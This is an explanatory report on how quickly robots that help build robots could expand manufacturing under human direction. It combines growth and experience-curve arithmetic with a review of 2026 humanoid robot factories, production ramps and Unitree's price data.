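# How Fast Robot-Built Robots Could Expand Manufacturing Under Human Direction

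## How robots that help make robots can speed up production

Industrial robots weld, lift, carry and assemble in place of human workers. Some of them work in factories that make more robots, which creates a feedback loop. Robots add to output, their owners invest some of that output in more robots and the plant they need, and manufacturers learn from each batch how to build the next one more cheaply. How fast this loop can run, and whether it eventually reaches a limit, depends on a few quantities that are measurable in principle.

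The research organisation Forethought calls the fast version an industrial explosion, in which automated factories build more and better automated factories, and so on. Its report *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) warns against picturing this as humanoid robots assembling other humanoids. A single robot probably could not copy itself, but a whole set of factories, making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, might do so collectively. *Toward deep automation*, an essay on manufacturing, argues that a device that performs one motion might cost a hundredth as much as a general-purpose robot and work ten times as fast, so a production line of such devices could make a thousand times as much per dollar. Below, "robot" therefore means any machine that does work a person would otherwise do.

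### The growth equation

Suppose that putting one robot to work costs c, including its share of the factories, tools and power supply around it. In a year the robot yields net output worth v, after the bills for materials, electricity and repairs. The owners reinvest a share s of that output and people consume the rest. A fraction d of the robots wears out each year. The number of robots then grows at a yearly rate of

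g = s·v/c − d

The term s·v/c is the number of new robots that one existing robot pays for in a year. A quantity growing continuously at a steady annual rate g doubles in 0.69/g years (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2).

A fleet of 1,000 robots that cost $100,000 each (c) and yield $60,000 each a year (v) brings in $60 million a year. If the owners reinvest half of that (s = 0.5), the $30 million buys 300 robots a year while 100 wear out (d = 0.1). The growth rate g is then 0.2 a year, and the fleet doubles in about three and a half years. If c falls to $50,000 and nothing else changes, the same $30 million buys 600 robots, g rises to 0.5, and the doubling time drops to 1.4 years. Forethought's rule of thumb is that the growth rate doubles when robots become twice as easy to make. In this example it rises to two and a half times its earlier level, because purchases double while the number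 of robots wearing out stays at 100.

Doubling s would have had the same effect as halving c, because the growth rate depends on them only through the ratio s/c. The people who decide how much to consume can therefore influence the growth rate as much as the engineers who lower the cost.

The growth rate can also be negative. In the first example, the fleet shrinks if owners reinvest less than a sixth of its output. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) reaches a similar condition by treating humanoid robots as a population with births and deaths. Robot-made production sustains itself only if robots build new robots faster than old ones retire. Otherwise, the fleet can grow only if human-organised factories keep adding to it.

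Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar worked out versions of this equation for capital in general in 1939 and 1946. Critics soon objected that it treats output per machine as constant however many machines there are, when an extra lathe is little use without a machinist to run it. Domar had in mind an economy with enough unemployed people to run any new machine. Robots able to do the machinist's job could supply that labour instead, and most of the disagreement about robot-driven growth is over how close they could come to doing so.

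### What experience does to cost

The cost c does not stand still. In many industries unit cost has fallen by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubled, a pattern known as Wright's law or the experience curve:

cost = c0·(Q/Q0)^(−b)

Here c0 is the cost when cumulative production was Q0 units, Q is cumulative production now, and b sets how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the percentage fall per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). If the learning rate is 20%, then 2^(−b) = 0.8, so b ≈ 0.32, and three doublings roughly halve the cost.

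A learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2017) cites a survey in which the vast majority of learning rates lie between 5% and 40%. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, the writer Benjamin Todd applies a middle value of 20% to a humanoid robot costing $100,000. After ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase in cumulative production, the robot would cost around $10,000. Actual robot prices may not follow the middle of the range.

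Q is the total number of units ever made. Way and colleagues distinguish its effect from economies of scale, which depend on how much a factory makes now. Because each doubling of Q takes more units than the last, learning slows as a technology ages. If the world has made 10,000 robots, ten doublings bring the total to about 10 million, and ten more bring it to about 10 billion.

Some costs barely fall with experience. For most minerals and fossil fuels, Way and colleagues put b close to zero over the long run, and c includes much steel, copper and concrete. Suppose that half of the $100,000 in the example is the robot and half is plant and materials whose cost never falls. Ten doublings cut the robot's half from $50,000 to about $5,400, but c as a whole falls only to about $55,400. The growth rate rises from 0.2 to 0.44 a year, and it could not exceed 0.5 even if the robots were free.

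There is also some doubt about whether making more of a product is what lowers its cost. Production of a successful technology tends to grow at a fairly steady pace, and in that case a cost that falls with each doubling of production looks much like a cost that falls every year regardless of production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that the two assumptions then give similar forecasts. The difference may not matter for past data, but it matters for a robot boom, because if cost falls mainly with time, building robots faster will not make them cheaper any sooner.

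### Cheaper robots, more robots, and robots in place of labour

Robots can get cheaper, become more numerous, or take over human work in making robots and the parts, machine tools, mines and power plants that robot production depends on. These changes can happen separately, though people often confuse them. Only the third creates a feedback loop in which robots help produce more robots.

Robots can become cheaper and more numerous without a loop in which robots help build robots. Solar power became about 20% cheaper with each doubling, on Todd's figures, although solar panels don't assemble other panels. Investors can pay for more robots, and human workers can build them. Denain and Rivière (2026) study this situation in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report from the research group Epoch AI. They assume ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers, and mostly set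 aside robots that build robots.

Sales figures alone will not show whether growth comes from robots helping to make robots. In the model that Zaccone and colleagues fit to industry forecasts, human-organised production speeds up as the installed stock of robots grows, because the surrounding industry grows with it. They note that this "does not imply that androids manufacture androids". A better test would be to count the human hours that go into each finished robot, including those at suppliers.

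Those hours matter because more investment does not add more people. If every robot takes 100 hours of human work, a workforce that can supply a million hours a year can make at most 10,000 robots a year, however cheap the other inputs become. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how readily producers can swap one input for another. When the elasticity between machines and labour is below 1, production needs both, and as *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) explains, adding machines cannot sustain growth unless technology also keeps raising what labour can do. When it is above 1, adding machines can sustain growth on its own.

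Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses the same point to explain today's slow growth. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.) Rich economies consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of their investment replaces worn-out capital. More factories would be of little use because nobody would be free to staff them. Once industry can manufacture its workers too, reinvesting a much larger share makes sense. In the growth equation, automation keeps v from falling as machines multiply, which gives owners a reason to raise s.

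Automating every step of robot production would be difficult. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an autonomous material economy would have to extract materials, make parts, assemble robots, build whole factories and power plants, and produce the chips that train the AI controlling the robots. The paper names control and cost as the main barriers to robots with the necessary dexterity.

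Even a loop that closes technically might depend on savings from outside it. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) point out that workers' savings help to finance automation, while automation may shrink the wages from which workers save. They define breakaway as the point at which savings from machine income, including income from AI that does labour, cover all the investment that continued automation requires. Further automation can strengthen breakaway even if it lowers total output, provided it shifts enough income towards owners who reinvest it. The result depends on their assumption that each kind of income has a fixed savings rate.

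Outside investment helps at the start. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* presents a simple model in which investors put a fixed fraction of national output into a self-reproducing robot sector. A larger fraction makes total output double sooner but does not change the sector's long-run growth rate, because the sector's own reinvestment eventually far exceeds the outside investment.

### Limits on speed and limits on size

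Together, the two formulas imply that growth speeds up, because building more robots adds experience, which lowers c and so raises g. If wear is negligible and c follows Wright's law all the way down, total production grows at a rate proportional to Q^(1+b), or Q^1.32 at a 20% learning rate. With any power above 1, the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) derives this result for AI systems that improve AI.

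Ord does not think anything real will do that, and neither does anyone else in the debate as far as Ord knows. Ord expects the first limit to be the generation time, which is the time needed to go once round the feedback loop, because a vertical climb is possible only if that time shrinks towards zero. Ord writes about software, but the argument applies even more strongly to factories, since pouring concrete and installing machine tools takes longer than an afternoon. A cost that cannot fall below some floor limits growth more simply. In the example above, g could approach 0.5 a year but never pass it.

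Growth of this kind has a bounded rate, which means it continues but no faster than some maximum. Growth with a bounded level slows and stops as output nears a ceiling, which might come from limits on energy or land, scarce labour, or people not wanting more. The table compares a made-up example of each, both starting from an output of 100. In the bounded-rate example, output grows by 25% in the first year and 50% in the second, then doubles every year, which is its maximum rate. In the bounded-level example, output would double every year if it had no ceiling, but its ceiling is 1,000.

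| Year | Bounded rate: output | Growth over the next year | Bounded level: output | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 25% | 100 | 82% |
| 2 | 188 | 100% | 308 | 53% |
| 4 | 750 | 100% | 640 | 22% |
| 6 | 3,000 | 100% | 877 | 7% |
| 8 | 12,000 | 100% | 966 | 2% |

At year 2, the economy heading for a ceiling is the larger of the two, so a few years of rapid growth are weak evidence of where growth will end.

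Zaccone and colleagues get several of these outcomes from one equation by changing how each additional robot affects the productivity of the others. If it makes them slightly less productive, the robot population settles at a fixed size. If it doesn't affect their productivity, growth is exponential. If it makes them more productive, growth accelerates, although a fleet with a high retirement rate may dwindle away unless it first passes a critical size. They also caution that an apparent ceiling may last only until a new technology lifts it. The limits can also combine, so a robot economy might double no faster than once a year and still stop at ten times its original size.

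### Why a payback time of weeks does not mean doubling in weeks

A robot's payback time, the time it takes to earn what it cost to make, can be very short. Binder considers a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour. It replaces about $260,000 of labour a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. If c includes only the robot's price and all earnings are reinvested, g is more than 8 a year, which gives a doubling time of about four weeks. But Binder estimates that output in a fully automated economy would double roughly every year.

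The two figures are compatible, because the first one leaves out most of c. A robot needs a building, machine tools, steel to shape and electricity before it can produce anything, and doubling the number of robots means doubling all of these too. Robots are a small part of the total cost. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* puts the maximum growth rate at 0.56 a year when industry has to pay for robots and computers, and at 0.61 when labour is free. Even if robots were free, making their payback time zero, the economy would still take more than a year to double.

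A second problem with the six weeks is that $30 an hour is what human labour costs now, while it is scarce. After several doublings of the robot workforce, an extra robot's work would hardly be worth that much.

Forethought considers a similar case, in which a robot costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in about five months. The $100,000 includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because manufacturers spread that cost over many years. If the robot population is to double in a year, the factories have to double too, and they have to be paid for within that year. For a firm that now spreads the cost over ten years, the factory charge per robot goes up tenfold. If $20,000 of the original price was for the factory, that part becomes $200,000, the robot's total cost becomes $280,000, and the payback time rises from five months to fourteen. Forethought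 also expects steep penalties for building factories in weeks. Together, the two corrections raise its estimate to one or two years. It then lowers the estimate to about a year or less by assuming that cheap AI replaces the engineers and managers whose salaries are included in today's robot prices. Forethought calls the analysis a rough note, and the last step in particular is a guess.

Waiting costs something as well. Money in a half-finished factory earns nothing, and Denain and Rivière find that new factories take at least six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. If capacity arrives a time τ after its owners commit the money, the equation becomes

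g = (s·v/c)·e^(−gτ) − d

because the fleet that paid for today's new robots was smaller than today's fleet. Take the $30,000 robot again, with full reinvestment, 10% wear and a delay of half a year. The doubling time goes from four weeks to about fifteen, before anyone has spent a dollar on plant. Making the robot ten times cheaper brings it back only to about seven.

Payback time is better read as a measure of investors' demand for robots. If robots paid for themselves in six weeks, that demand would be strong enough that finance would no longer limit production. The pace would then depend on how quickly builders, miners and power companies, using human or robot workers, could supply everything else.

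### How much of the work people keep

All of this can happen under human direction, which can take quite different forms. In the weakest form, people set the goals of production and decide how much to reinvest, and machines do the rest. In a stronger form, people also manage the factories and engineer the products. In the strongest, they do some of the physical work too. The seven cases that follow differ mainly in how much of this work people do.

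| Case | People set goals and reinvestment | People manage and engineer | People do physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot factories in 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Factories run by people, scaled up | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robots do most tasks, people the remainder | Yes | Yes | Some |
| Fully automated economy | Yes | No | No |
| Change from today's economy to an automated one | Yes | No | No |
| Machines designed to copy themselves | Yes | Yes | Little or none |
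| Production redesigned by superintelligent AI | Yes | No | No |

Economists have modelled the change from today's economy as if every job were automated on the first day. A real change would be messier, and Binder thinks it plausible that more people would work in factories while the boom lasted. Forethought expects an early stage in which AI systems direct human labourers, because software can take over planning before robots are good at manual work.

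Even the weakest form of human direction gives people a powerful control, the share of output that is reinvested. But a reader commenting on *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, the first article in the series, objected that as long as people are in charge, the economy can grow only as fast as people want more things, and nobody wants a new car every other day. Another commenter replied that states can always want more, since an arms race has no natural stopping point. Ordinary consumption also leaves room for growth. Binder estimates that bringing the whole world up to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or a little over three doublings. The objection is therefore weak for the first few doublings and much stronger by the tenth, unless the people who set the goals want something other than consumption.

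## What robots do in the robot factories of 2026

People still do every kind of work in the robot factories of 2026, from deciding how many robots to build to attaching the robots' hands. But several companies say that robots build robots in their plants, which is partly true. How much this matters for growth depends on which steps the robots do and how many hours of human work those steps would otherwise take.

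### UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou

UBTECH, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, began production at a new plant in Liuzhou on 12 September 2026. According to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026), the plant covers 14,000 square metres and has a planned capacity of more than 10,000 humanoids a year, with a target rate of one every ten minutes. At that rate, 10,000 robots would take about 1,670 hours, so the plant would need roughly one shift a day to make them. Running day and night, it could make about five times as many, if UBTECH could find enough parts and buyers.

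*每10分钟下线1台 机器人造机器人！优必选超级智慧工厂年规划产能超万台* (张 and 刘, 2026) gives the fullest account of the work inside these factories. At UBTECH's plant, the company's own Cruzr robots unstack boxes, feed parts to the line and carry materials, using 3D cameras to cope with boxes that are out of place. Each unfinished robot sits on a rotating bench instead of a conventional moving line, and driverless carts bring parts to it. Collaborative robot arms, which can work safely beside people, help with assembly, as do power-assist manipulators, which take the weight of a heavy part while a worker guides it into position.

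Each humanoid needs more than 2,000 screws of over 50 types, so at its design pace the plant must tighten more than three screws a second. A tightening system supplies the screws, sets the torque and records the result. Finished robots then go through more than four hours of tests and a visual inspection from all sides (Kanchwala, 2026, *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*). Driverless vehicles and forklifts move the robots between assembly, testing and an automated store that holds 112 of them, less than a day's output if the plant ran around the clock.

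UBTECH describes in detail what the machines do but says very little about what the people do, so the right-hand column of this table is partly inferred from the equipment.

| Step | What machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Moving materials | Cruzr robots unstack, load and carry; driverless carts transport | Work alongside the Cruzr robots |
| Fitting parts | Collaborative arms assist; power-assist manipulators take the weight | Guide heavy parts, and probably do most of the delicate fitting |
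| Screwdriving | A system feeds screws, sets torque and keeps records | Possibly hold the tools |
| Testing | Equipment runs the whole-robot tests and visual inspection | Probably find and repair faults |
| Storage | Driverless vehicles and forklifts move finished robots | Little |
| Planning | Software schedules work and deliveries | Design the robots, set up the plant and decide what to build |

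The Cruzr robots are the only UBTECH products in the middle column that clearly do a factory worker's job. Most of the rest is factory automation that a car plant might also use. If every Cruzr in the building stopped, people with forklifts could probably do its work with little loss of output. For now, UBTECH may gain more from testing and showing the robots there than from their labour.

Demand could also keep output below the planned capacity. UBTECH sold 16,123 humanoids in the first half of 2026, but Gasgoo reports that only 921 were full-size. At that pace, full-size sales would use less than a fifth of the new plant's capacity.

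### XPENG and Agile Robots

The carmaker XPENG launched a production line for its IRON humanoid in Guangzhou on 8 September. The company told Xinhua that machines carry out more than 80% of the line's core processes. Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026) describes an IRON going through automated final assembly and walking off the line. At Agile Robots' plant in Munich, robots also assemble robots, including the company's Agile ONE humanoid, but people still do the hardest parts, such as hands and final assembly, according to Koetsier's *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* (2026).

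XPENG's 80% is a share of processes, which can be very different from a share of labour. Suppose building a robot takes ten steps. Eight of them need half an hour of human work each, and the other two need six hours each. Automating those eight steps automates 80% of the process but cuts human work only from 16 hours to 12.

Hands are a weak point for both companies. IRON has 76 degrees of freedom (independent ways its joints can move), 42 of them in its two hands. XPENG's chairman, He Xiaopeng, said in November that the hands were still at an early stage of development, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Production Set for January 2027, Official Debut Slated for Q2* (2026). Building hands is delicate work, and robots cannot take it over if their own hands are not yet capable of it.

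IRON will do little to build more IRONs. Its first jobs will be greeting customers, guiding visitors, and doing inspections and carrying small items in XPENG's own industrial parks. XPENG plans to sell about 98% of production to commercial partners at more than 300,000 yuan ($45,000) each, as Modern Robotics reports in *XPeng's IRON humanoid gets a job as a store assistant* (2026). The production line uses specialised equipment, so making more IRONs will not speed it up unless XPENG also buys more of that equipment.

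### FANUC did this decades ago

FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robot arms, has long used its own robots to assemble others. In 2003 the magazine *Business 2.0* described a FANUC factory where robots built about 50 robots a day and could run unattended for up to 30 days. By that measure, FANUC had automated more of its assembly in 2003 than Agile Robots has today.

FANUC's use of robots to build robots did not lead to explosive growth. The company made its 500,000th robot in 2017 and its millionth in 2023, so its cumulative output took about six years to double. FANUC sold most of its robots to other manufacturers, so it had no reason to build more than they would buy. Automating robot assembly also leaves most of the supply chain unchanged, and FANUC still needed people to design new models and maintain the machines.

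Conventional robot arms repeat movements that engineers have programmed, usually on parts that arrive in a known position. A new product may need new programs and new fixtures to hold the parts. A robot that can cope with a misplaced box could move to a different job with less engineering. This adaptability is the main thing the Cruzr robots add to FANUC's example, though so far they have used it only to carry boxes.

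### PrimeBOT's 37 days

Of these factories, the one that grew fastest belongs to PrimeBOT, a subsidiary of a company that the Chinese robot maker AgiBot controls. Its daily assembly capacity rose from 10 robots to 240 in 37 days, according to Xinhua's *A peek inside China's fast-growing robot production line* (2026). PrimeBOT finished its 5,000th robot on 25 October and its 10,000th on 8 November.

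A 24-fold rise in 37 days means doubling every eight days. If PrimeBOT kept that up for another six months, it would be making nearly two billion robots a day. The reasons this cannot happen also explain why the eight-day doubling is not a growth rate in the sense of the growth equation.

PrimeBOT was using more of the capacity of a line it had already set up. Xinhua's *A robot rolls off assembly line every 2.5 minutes* (2026) gave the line's pace as one robot every two and a half minutes on 23 September, and the company quoted the same pace a month later. At that pace, 240 robots take ten hours. The 5,000 robots between the two milestones average about 357 a day, which would need 15 hours a day at the same pace, or extra equipment. Adding a second shift can double output almost immediately, but three eight-hour shifts fill the day, and after that PrimeBOT needs another line.

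It also needs parts and workers from outside. Yicai Global's *China's Swancor Hits Limit Up as Robot Output Reaches 10,000 Units* (2026) reports that Lens Technology makes the robots under contract. A small buyer can increase its orders 24-fold if its suppliers have spare capacity or can divert parts from other customers. The suppliers cannot all increase their output 24-fold in the same 37 days, because they would have to build factories first. PrimeBOT's ramp therefore shows how quickly an existing supply chain can start making a new product, but it is weak evidence of how quickly the supply chain can grow. For comparison, figures that Kanchwala cites put China's output of industrial robots in the first seven months of 2026 at 28.5% above a year earlier, a rate that would double output in a little under three years.

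Doubling the cumulative total in two weeks is even less informative, because a line running at a constant rate also doubles its total, though each doubling takes longer. At 357 robots a day, PrimeBOT would need four weeks to go from 10,000 to 20,000 and eight more to reach 40,000.

Finally, PrimeBOT's robots do not help build each other. The two models start at 19,999 yuan (about $3,000) and are used mainly for companionship, education and filming (Zhang, 2026, *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*). They also cost much less than factory robots. UBTECH earns about 640,000 yuan in revenue per full-size humanoid sold, so a day's output of 240 PrimeBOT robots is worth about as much as seven or eight UBTECH humanoids.

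### Capacity, robots made and robots at work

Tesla's production of its Optimus humanoid has fallen short of its plans. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company was building several hundred a week in September, but the robots' hands broke, suppliers could not keep up, and the AI did not carry over well to new tasks. In October, Tesla said that production had started on its high-volume lines in Fremont, California. It called this an "Early Ramp" and gave no output target (EconoTimes, *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target*, 2026).

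Tesla is building a much larger plant in Texas, with a long-term planned capacity of 10 million robots a year (Zhou, 2026, *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up*). That is nearly 400 times the 26,000 a year that a plant making 500 robots a week would produce. In September, about six months after construction began, builders had put up most of the steel frame and were pouring concrete floors. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, now expects a useful Optimus at scale in the last quarter of 2027 but has not said how many robots that means (Hale, 2026, *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*).

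The American company Figure announced its BotQ factory in March 2025, with a first line meant to make up to 12,000 humanoids a year, and said its own robots would help build others. The best-documented job for its current model, Figure 03, is at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robots there take mixed parts out of large containers and put them on trolleys in the order the assembly line needs, according to Küstür (2026), in *BMW'nin yeni fabrika çalışanı Figure 03 robotu oldu*. Automated vehicles then take the trolleys to the line, where people fit the parts to cars.

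| Maker | Capacity | Robots made | Work the robots do |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBTECH, Liuzhou | More than 10,000 a year planned | No plant total; company sold 921 full-size robots in the first half of 2026 | Some move materials in the plant itself |
| XPENG | One every 2.5 minutes at full capacity | Mass production due in January 2027 | Greeting and guiding visitors |
| Agile Robots, Munich | No figure | Company aims to ship thousands of units in 2026 | Mostly industrial work |
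| PrimeBOT | 240 a day | 10,000 by 8 November 2026 | Companionship, education and filming |
| Tesla, Fremont | No target | Several hundred a week in September 2026 | Musk expects useful robots at scale in late 2027 |
| Figure | Up to 12,000 a year on the first line (2025 plan) | No figure | Sorting parts at BMW |

XPENG's figure in the second column comes from *XPeng's IRON Humanoid Is Heading to the Factory Floor* (Faisal, 2026). With one eight-hour shift a day, 250 days a year, it would mean 48,000 robots a year. The IRONs working in public in late November were eight machines that greeted and guided visitors at XPENG's stand at the Guangzhou motor show, according to ifanr's *小鹏集团亮相2026广州车展* (2026).

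Even counts of finished robots are hard to compare. Zhang cites a market research firm that ranks AgiBot first in the world, with about 8,400 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, but UBTECH reported almost twice as many sales for the same period. The ranking presumably leaves out most of UBTECH's smaller models.

The last column matters most for growth, but companies give the fewest numbers for it. A robot in a warehouse waiting for a buyer has zero net output (v in the growth equation), and if a robot needs constant repair, its net output may be negative. A robot greeting visitors may still contribute to growth by earning money that XPENG can reinvest, but it does not relieve any shortage of people to build robots.

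### Following one robot's parts upstream

Final assembly is the last of many production stages. Gasgoo lists high-strength steel, a magnesium-aluminium alloy, solid-state batteries and three of XPENG's Turing chips among the materials and components in an IRON. If each of the robot's 76 degrees of freedom has its own motor, a line that finishes a robot every two and a half minutes uses a motor about every two seconds. Many of those motors also need a reducer, a set of gears that converts fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement.

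Machines already do most of the shaping at this stage. Automatic machine tools cut and grind the gears, and winding machines wrap copper wire for the motors. People set the machines up, replace worn tools, check the parts and repair breakdowns. Wiring is more manual. Another of PrimeBOT's contract manufacturers makes car wiring harnesses, the bundles of cable that connect electrical parts. Workers still assemble many harnesses by hand because floppy cables are hard for robots to handle.

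In a modern chip factory, automated carriers move the wafers and people rarely touch them. People mostly work on engineering, maintenance, and building the factory and its equipment. At some large mines the trucks drive themselves, and a steelworks needs few workers for each tonne of steel. People still maintain the trucks, rebuild the furnaces and open new mines.

In the broad sense of "robot" used earlier, robots replace labour at almost every stage from the mine to the finished humanoid, but humanoids do so at very few. Making more humanoids does not produce more gear grinders or self-driving trucks. To expand manufacturing, humanoids would have to help make those machines or take over jobs that people still do.

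Robots will most likely start with machine tending, which means putting parts into a machine and taking them out. AgiBot's G2 robot went to a factory in Nanchang in December 2025 for loading and unloading tests, and later joined a working production line there. Gasgoo's *AgiBot's 15,000th Embodied Robot Officially Rolls Off Production Line* (2026) reports that the company delivered its 15,000th robot, another G2, to the same manufacturer in June. A robot that can do this job reliably could do similar work in a factory that makes motors or reducers. Repairing the machines would be harder, because each fault may be different.

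Automating final assembly alone would raise output little if most of the human work is upstream. In the earlier example, a million hours of human work a year was enough for 10,000 robots, at 100 hours each. Suppose that 10 of those hours are in final assembly, the part that visitors see. If robots took over all 10, the same workforce could make about 11,100 robots a year, only 11% more.

### What would show that the loop is closing

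To show that its robots are speeding up robot production, a company could publish the human hours needed to build each robot, the share of the work its own robots do, and how both change from batch to batch. Line speed and the number of robots in the building are poor substitutes for these measures.

The count of human hours per robot should include suppliers' hours, because otherwise a company could lower it by buying finished arms instead of assembling them. It should also include the hours of people who control the robots remotely, repair them or develop them. Nearly 10,000 people from XPENG's car business are supporting IRON's development, according to Gasgoo. If each spent 200 hours on it, their work would add an average of 200 hours per robot over the first 10,000 robots, but only 20 over the first 100,000. Human hours per robot can therefore fall steeply just because production grows.

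This is why the share of work done by the company's own robots also matters. Suppose human work falls from 100 hours per robot to 50. If engineers achieved this with a simpler design that needs half as many screws, making more robots will not by itself produce the next saving. But if the company's own robots took over the other 50 hours, each new batch adds to the workforce that can build the next one. The company could measure its robots' share by estimating how long people would have taken to do the same tasks.

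The trend should cover several batches of a similar product, because a single new robot model could raise the share once and then leave it unchanged for years, much as automated assembly did at FANUC.

The share would be more informative than the number of robots at work, because a robot factory would not need many capable robots. IRON can run for an hour and a half after 20 minutes of charging, so it could work about 7,200 hours a year if it never broke down. At half a person's speed, it would replace about 3,600 hours of human work. About 280 such robots could supply the million hours in the example, and the Liuzhou plant, running continuously at its design pace, could build them in two days. UBTECH and its suppliers still employ people for this work, which suggests that humanoids cannot yet do most of it, or cannot do it cheaply enough.

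## How fast factories run by people could raise robot output

People could make robots much faster than they do in 2026 if robots were useful enough to attract more buyers. Two estimates of how much faster exclude any speedup from robots building other robots. In January 2025, Todd argued that converted car factories could make about a billion humanoids a year within five years. In April 2026, Denain and Rivière judged 5 to 10 million a year plausible three years after a surge in demand. Both estimates are for robots that can do most manual jobs, which no company sells yet.

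The two figures differ by a factor of 100 to 200. Todd allows two extra years, which explains roughly a factor of 10. Most of the rest comes from treating a robot as a small car, although robots need high-precision gears that cars do not.

### A billion robots from car factories

Todd starts with the $100,000 robot described earlier, made at 10,000 a year. At a learning rate of 20%, ten doublings of output cut its cost to about $10,700, which is close to the cost of making a car. Because a humanoid contains only a tenth as much material as a car, Todd thinks the cost could eventually fall another tenfold, to $1,000, but doubles this to $2,000 in case the parts for fine movement stay expensive. The learning rate alone gives a similar figure at a larger scale. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes nearly 17 doublings, which would cut the cost to about $2,500.

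A $10,000 robot that works day and night for three years costs about 40 cents an hour. Maintenance roughly doubles that, and electricity adds three cents. Running the AI might cost $10 an hour at first, but Todd expects this to fall by a factor of three each year. At these prices, demand could reach a billion robots a year.

To see whether industry could supply them, Todd compares the weight of robots with that of cars. Carmakers produce about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg. That is the weight of 1.7 billion robots at 80 kg each. Todd assumes that converted factories would manage half of that, about 840 million, and rounds it up to a billion. The precedent is the Second World War, when car companies switched to making planes and tanks within a few years.

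This estimate depends almost entirely on converting car plants to make robots. If output only doubled each year, as Tesla's car production did in many years, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years. At 30% growth a year, which Todd says many large companies have sustained, it would take 44 years. Getting there in five years would require tenfold growth every year. Once the car plants have been converted, further growth has to come from new factories.

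A reader with manufacturing experience told Todd that the factory is very rarely the bottleneck. Car plants depend on surrounding suppliers for motors, pumps and seats, and a shortage at any of them can stop the line. The same reader thought that humanoids had more in common with surgical robots than with cars, and that moving from hand-built machines to mass production would take 20 years. That forecast already looks too pessimistic, since several plants now finish a humanoid every few minutes.

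The point about suppliers has held up better. Tesla put its first Optimus lines in a Fremont building where it used to make cars, which is the kind of conversion Todd had in mind. But the company could not reuse the suppliers of a car's engine, brakes or seats. Musk told analysts in mid-2026 that "there is no existing supply chain" for the robot, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026).

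### What robots cost now

The best public evidence on robot prices comes from Unitree, a Chinese company that makes humanoid and four-legged robots. Its stock-market prospectus is available in English translation (saranormous, 2026). The table's 2025 row combines figures from the prospectus with the three-year sales total in China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) and the revenue figure in Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026).

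| Year | Humanoids sold | Total sold so far | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 5 | 593,400 yuan ($89,000) |
| 2024 | 410 | 415 | 260,700 yuan ($39,000) |
| 2025 | 5,217 | 5,632 | 166,000 yuan ($25,000) |

Going from 5 robots to 5,632 is just over ten doublings, the same number as in Todd's calculation. Over those doublings, Unitree's average price fell by 72%, or about 12% per doubling. A 20% learning rate would have cut it by 89%. Starting from 2024 instead, so that the result doesn't depend on the first five robots, gives 11% per doubling.

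Prices are an imperfect guide to costs, though. Unitree sold only a full-size humanoid in 2023 and mostly smaller ones later, so some of the price fall came from the change in size. But the share of revenue Unitree kept after production costs rose from 44% in 2023 to 59% in the first nine months of 2025, so costs fell faster than prices. If humanoids earned the same margin as the company's other products, the cost of making one fell by about 15% per doubling.

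Unitree's margins began to fall in 2026, from 58% in the first quarter to 51% in the third, according to Z Finance's *宇树上市首份季报* (2026). A 16% price cut with no change in costs would be enough to cause this drop. 胡 (2026), in *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%*, reports that some humanoid models across the industry are getting cheaper while competition grows. A learning rate calculated from 2026 prices could therefore be too high.

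Unitree's four-legged robots have a longer record. Their average price fell from 38,600 yuan in 2022 to 27,200 in the first nine months of 2025, a drop of 9% per doubling of cumulative sales if the count starts in 2022. The true figure is higher, because Unitree launched its first model in 2017 and including the earlier sales reduces the number of doublings since 2022. All of these rates fall within the usual range for manufactured goods, but Todd's 20% is at the optimistic end of the rates seen for robots so far.

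The next table shows how the cost of Todd's $100,000 robot would fall at different learning rates. The last column gives its hourly cost after ten doublings, assuming it works continuously for three years.

| Fall in cost per doubling | Cost after ten doublings | Hardware cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $59,900 | $2.28 |
| 12% (Unitree's prices) | $27,900 | $1.06 |
| 15% (Unitree's costs, roughly) | $19,700 | $0.75 |
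| 20% (Todd) | $10,700 | $0.41 |
| 40% | $600 | $0.02 |

Even at the slowest of these learning rates, the hardware would cost far less than a worker in a rich country, so the learning rate matters less to Todd's argument than it seems. A robot that could work around the clock would sell in huge numbers at $60,000.

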